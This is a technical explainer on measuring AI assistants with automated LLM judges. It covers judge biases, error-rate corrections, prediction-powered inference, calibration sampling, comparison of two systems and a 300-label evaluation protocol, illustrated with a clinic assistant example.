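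Suppose people would prefer assistant A to assistant B in 75% of comparisons. A judge picks whichever answer comes first in 60% of comparisons, spread evenly over the test, and agrees with people in the rest. After the correction, those 60% become ties, A wins 30% and B wins 10%. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 60% and B 40%. The ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 20, and a small test might not detect it.

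The same thing happened to the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, which was 6.7 points with ties included and 21.1 points among pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times. The larger figure isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs may differ from the rest and came disproportionately from the more consistent judges. But because the two figures differ so much, evaluators should report how often verdicts reversed as well as the final win rates.

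Text that adds no content can sway some automated judges. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, used pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which contained such text. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added text 85.8% of the time, although the right verdict was a tie. This bias raises the win rate of answers that only look better supported. Testing a judge on pairs with identical content detects the bias, because any consistent preference must come from the presentation.

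Stricter instructions removed the unwarranted preference, and judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, but they did worse on subtler comparisons. The researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under a fairly strict prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer 71.5% of the time and called most of the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

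A tie is correct when two answers have the same content, and it may be a fair expression of uncertainty when people also can't choose between them. But when people consistently prefer one answer, a tie hides a difference that the evaluation should detect. An overall tie rate doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show whether a correction worked. For the clinic, a judge that called almost everything a tie could miss that a new version of the assistant had stopped mentioning the time limit on the cancellation charge.

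Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two steps. A model first rewrites each answer in a common format that keeps its conclusions, evidence and omissions, and a judge then compares the rewritten versions. Judges using this method chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of the subtle comparisons, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single request. The first step explicitly records missing evidence, so part of the judging may happen there.

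Before adopting any correction, a developer should test it both on pairs of answers that people have confirmed differ slightly in quality and on pairs that don't differ. With a good correction, the judge still picks the better answer when there is one and calls a tie when there isn't.

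## How can judge verdicts be turned into a defensible score?

Suppose an automated judge marks 800 of 1,000 answers from the clinic's assistant as faithful. A reported score of 80% would be correct only if the judge rejected as many faithful answers as it accepted unfaithful ones. If people also label a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error, correct the score and calculate a valid margin of error.

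### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Let θ be the true share of good answers, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a share q1 of the good answers and a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q1 + q0 − 1) + (1 − q0), and therefore

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1)

With a raw rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, the corrected rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. If 667 of the 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 633 of them and about 167 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 800, which matches the raw rate.

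Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate of good answers. The clinic's judge overstates the score if fewer than 91% of the answers are good and understates it if more are. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors nearly cancelled in the FACTS test because the true rate there was close to that judge's break-even rate of about 76%.

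### Estimating the error rates

The error rates come from a calibration sample, which is a set of answers scored by both people and the judge. Suppose people label 300 further answers from the assistant and find 200 good and 100 bad. If the judge passed 190 of the good answers and failed 50 of the bad ones, its estimated rates of correct verdicts are 0.95 on good answers and 0.50 on bad ones.

Another 100 bad answers might have given a specificity of 0.45 or 0.55, and the corrected rate would then have been 0.63 or 0.70. The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty from judging only 1,000 answers. The standard error is approximately

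√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1)

where n is the number of answers in the main test, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. For the clinic, this gives a 95% margin of ±0.10. Treating the error rates as exact would shrink it to ±0.055. The usual interval around the raw rate, 0.775 to 0.825, doesn't contain the corrected rate at all.

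Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which also includes a small-sample adjustment, on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. They used 1,000 test answers, 200 calibration labels and 21 true rates between 0 and 1, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled.

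The denominator, q1 + q0 − 1, is Youden's J. A judge with a J of 0 passes good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about θ. The closer J is to 0, the more the correction magnifies errors in the raw rate. A one-point error moves the corrected rate by 2.2 points when J is 0.45, and by 20 points when J is 0.05. J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so the best judges in Hobbs and Hinson's test had a J of about 0.6 overall, and leading judges had only about 0.2 on ExpertQA.

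### Choosing which answers to label

Good and bad answers don't contribute equally to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, to get rough error rates, and then dividing the budget so that

bad answers ÷ good answers ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1)]

For their simulated judge and a system that is right 90% of the time, the rule assigns 50 of 200 labels to bad answers and 150 to good ones. By the standard error formula, this makes the interval about 13% narrower than an equal split would. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, so it suits the clinic's judge less well. With 300 labels, it would assign 132 to bad answers, while the full formula would assign 160, but the resulting margins of error differ by only about 1%.

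Because nobody knows which answers are bad until someone has labelled them, an analyst might use the judge's verdicts to choose what to label, taking 150 answers that it passed and 150 that it failed. Unless the analyst weights the labels to undo the imbalance, this badly distorts the error rates. In the clinic example, sensitivity would appear to be 0.83 and specificity 0.80, and the "corrected" rate would be 0.96 instead of 0.67. A simple random sample avoids the problem.

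A random sample of labeled answers also gives an estimate without the judge. In the clinic's sample, 200 of 300 answers were good, a rate of 0.67 with a margin of ±0.053, about half the margin of the corrected score. The corrected score is less precise because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the assistant's rate of good answers directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even when the judge can score an unlimited number of answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

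### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a random sample. It measures the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

Among the clinic's 300 labelled answers, the judge failed 10 good ones (+1 each) and passed 50 bad ones (−1 each). The average difference is −40 ÷ 300, or −0.13, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. The same formula works for scores on a scale, such as completeness, where sensitivity and specificity have no direct meaning.

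A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. The analyst calculates the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.48 for the clinic. The table compares the methods on the clinic's figures, using each method's large-sample formulas.

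| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.80 | ±0.025 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 0.67 | ±0.102 |
| Basic PPI | 0.67 | ±0.054 |
| Human labels alone | 0.67 | ±0.053 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | ±0.047 |

The judge helps only a little here. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

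effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − labels ÷ all answers)]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. For the clinic, ρ² is 0.28, so 300 labels and 1,000 further verdicts are worth about 383 labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, they would be worth about 770. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels per system, and 15 as the absolute minimum.

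Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the pattern in the table is general. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation, and the judge is imperfect but better than chance, basic PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ does at least as well as basic PPI. In simulations with both of the judge's error rates at 40%, the sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

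They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other chatbots, using labels for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27–0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.76–0.96 for the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. But with the standard formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals roughly 0.23–0.26 wide. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and probably added little or nothing.

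*ARES* (2023) applied PPI to RAG systems soon after PPI was published. It trained small judges on synthetic examples to score the relevance of the retrieved passages and the faithfulness and relevance of the answers. It then used PPI with a small set of human labels to put confidence intervals around the scores.

### When the labels come from other answers

The correction by sensitivity and specificity has an advantage over PPI when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the answers under evaluation. Suppose the clinic improves its assistant until 90% of its answers are faithful, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The raw rate becomes 0.905. Correcting it with the old error rates gives exactly 0.90, but PPI with the old labels subtracts the old average error and gives 0.77. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a true rate of 0.50 in the test sample and between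 0.25 and 0.75 in the calibration sample. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, and the correction by sensitivity and specificity was not.

Reusing one set of labelled answers for every new system is valid only if the judge is equally good at detecting each system's mistakes, and often it isn't.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose two assistants are both right 70% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.50 for Assistant A and 0.80 for Assistant B, perhaps because A's mistakes are subtler. The raw rates are 0.815 for A and 0.725 for B, so A seems to lead by nine points. The table shows the scores after correction with different error rates.

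| Error rates used | Assistant A | Assistant B | Apparent lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw rates) | 0.815 | 0.725 | 0.09 |
| A's rates for both | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B's rates for both | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| The average of A's and B's rates for both | 0.775 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
| Each assistant's own rates | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Correcting two systems' scores with the same judge error rates divides the raw difference between them by J. Since J is less than 1 for an imperfect judge, this correction widens the gap. As long as J is positive, it can't change which system ranks first, so it can't fix a wrong ranking.

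Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. The shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers only, as a team might do if it had labelled its existing system's answers and then tried a new system.

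The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
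| PPI++, separate | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the shared correction gave a confident but wrong winner. The J values were a clear warning, at 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead. An unlucky sample may explain the overstatement, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is this weak, and Fiedler divided the questions only once.

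The mathematics result is more worrying because the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead where there was practically none. A statistically insignificant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction.

Judges that agree well with people overall can still produce false findings. Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics, and trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six judges agreed well with the raters (kappa 0.66). But the judges scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). With PPI and 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with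 300 different random samples of labels, PPI produced a false finding 3.7% of the time.

Separate calibration can add more noise than benefit when there are too few labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate and checked how often the whole order was right. With 10% of comparisons labelled, correction raised this rate from 0% to 37% when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% when GPT-4.1 was. With 40% labelled, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its rate from 61% to 75% on the smaller test set that remained.

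Fiedler proposes a checklist for published results:

- State what the score estimates, whether it is corrected, and by which method.
- Treat scores for one system and comparisons between systems as separate tasks.
- State how many labels the calibration used and whether the systems shared them.
- Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they cover.
- Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
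- For comparisons, also report the difference in J between the systems.
- Make weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems, instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

### Repeated runs and claims within answers

Running a judge five times on 1,000 answers still gives a sample of 1,000, because the runs repeat the same answers. Counting them as 5,000 separate answers would make the margin of error from the main test less than half as wide as it should be. Fiedler averaged five runs of Mistral Large for each question before calculating anything else. A team that uses a majority vote in the main test should also use it in the calibration sample, because the vote's sensitivity and specificity can differ from those of a single run.

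Running a judge more times also doesn't remove its bias. In the essay study by Sunkavalli, nine of twelve judges gave acceptably repeatable scores with a single run, and the other three needed two. Yet on a 1,000-point scale, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it. Money for a third run would usually be better spent on human labels.

Claims from the same answer are related too, since an assistant that misreads a page may make several false claims about it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this grouping. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent claims is to divide the total by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 40 answers of 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 claims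 provide about as much information as 172 independent ones.

The simplest approach is to have people label every claim in a randomly chosen answer, then calculate one human score and one judge score for that answer. PPI can use the difference between the two scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch in search, where people label single documents but the score is for the whole query. If the published figure is the share of answers with no unsupported claims, the calibration should also use whole-answer verdicts, because errors on single claims add up over a long answer.

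### New judge versions and separate attributes

Updating the judge can change the scores even if the assistant stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge models, and the average essay score changed by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. A faithfulness judge that gives yes/no verdicts needs a larger set, because each verdict contains less information than an essay score. If an update reverses 5% of verdicts, a set of 20 answers will show about one reversal.

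When the judge changes, the team can run the new version on the answers humans have already labelled and calculate new error rates without any further labelling. Sunkavalli recalibrated each version on 100 essays, which removed the false 133-point drop on average. Old and new scores are comparable only after this recalibration.

Each attribute in a rubric needs its own calibration, because a judge that recognises irrelevant answers may still miss unsupported ones. One sample can serve for all the attributes if people score every attribute of each answer. But a rare fault leaves few examples for estimating specificity. If 5% of 300 answers have a bad citation, there are only 15 examples, and an estimate of 0.50 would have a margin of about ±0.25. The calibration should use the same prompt as the main test, since scoring several attributes in one request can change the verdicts. If an answer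 passes only when it is both correct and faithful, the team should calibrate that combined verdict, because the judge's errors on the two attributes may be related.

For an attribute with three levels, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers at each true level. Estimating that table requires enough labelled answers at every level, so PPI is usually easier when the team needs only an average.

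### A protocol for 300 labels

Suppose the clinic's developers can afford 300 human labels and want to compare two versions of the assistant.

1. Use 50 labelled answers to improve the judge's prompt, then fix the prompt and the judge's version. Keep these 50 out of the calibration, because the judge will look better on them than on new answers.
2. Draw 125 test questions at random and have people label both versions' answers, 250 in total, on every attribute. The raters should see neither the judge's verdicts nor which version wrote the answer. Any errors they overlook will carry over into the corrected scores.
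3. Run the judge on every answer in the test, including the labelled ones, in exactly the same way.
4. For each version and attribute, calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and ρ². If ρ² is below 0.2, report the human labels alone.
5. Otherwise, use PPI++ with each version's own labels. Calculate the difference between the versions question by question, so that both answers to a question stay together. At pass rates near 0.70, the labels alone would give the difference to within about ±0.11, so this budget can't settle a gap of a few points.
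6. Choose an interval that suits the sample size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Arawjo's simulations found that most bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, are too narrow with fewer than 100.
7. Publish the raw and corrected scores with the items on Fiedler's checklist, the judge's exact version and prompt, how the team drew the sample, and how often the raters agreed.
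8. Run any new judge on the stored labelled answers before using it. When the assistant changes, label a new random sample of its answers.
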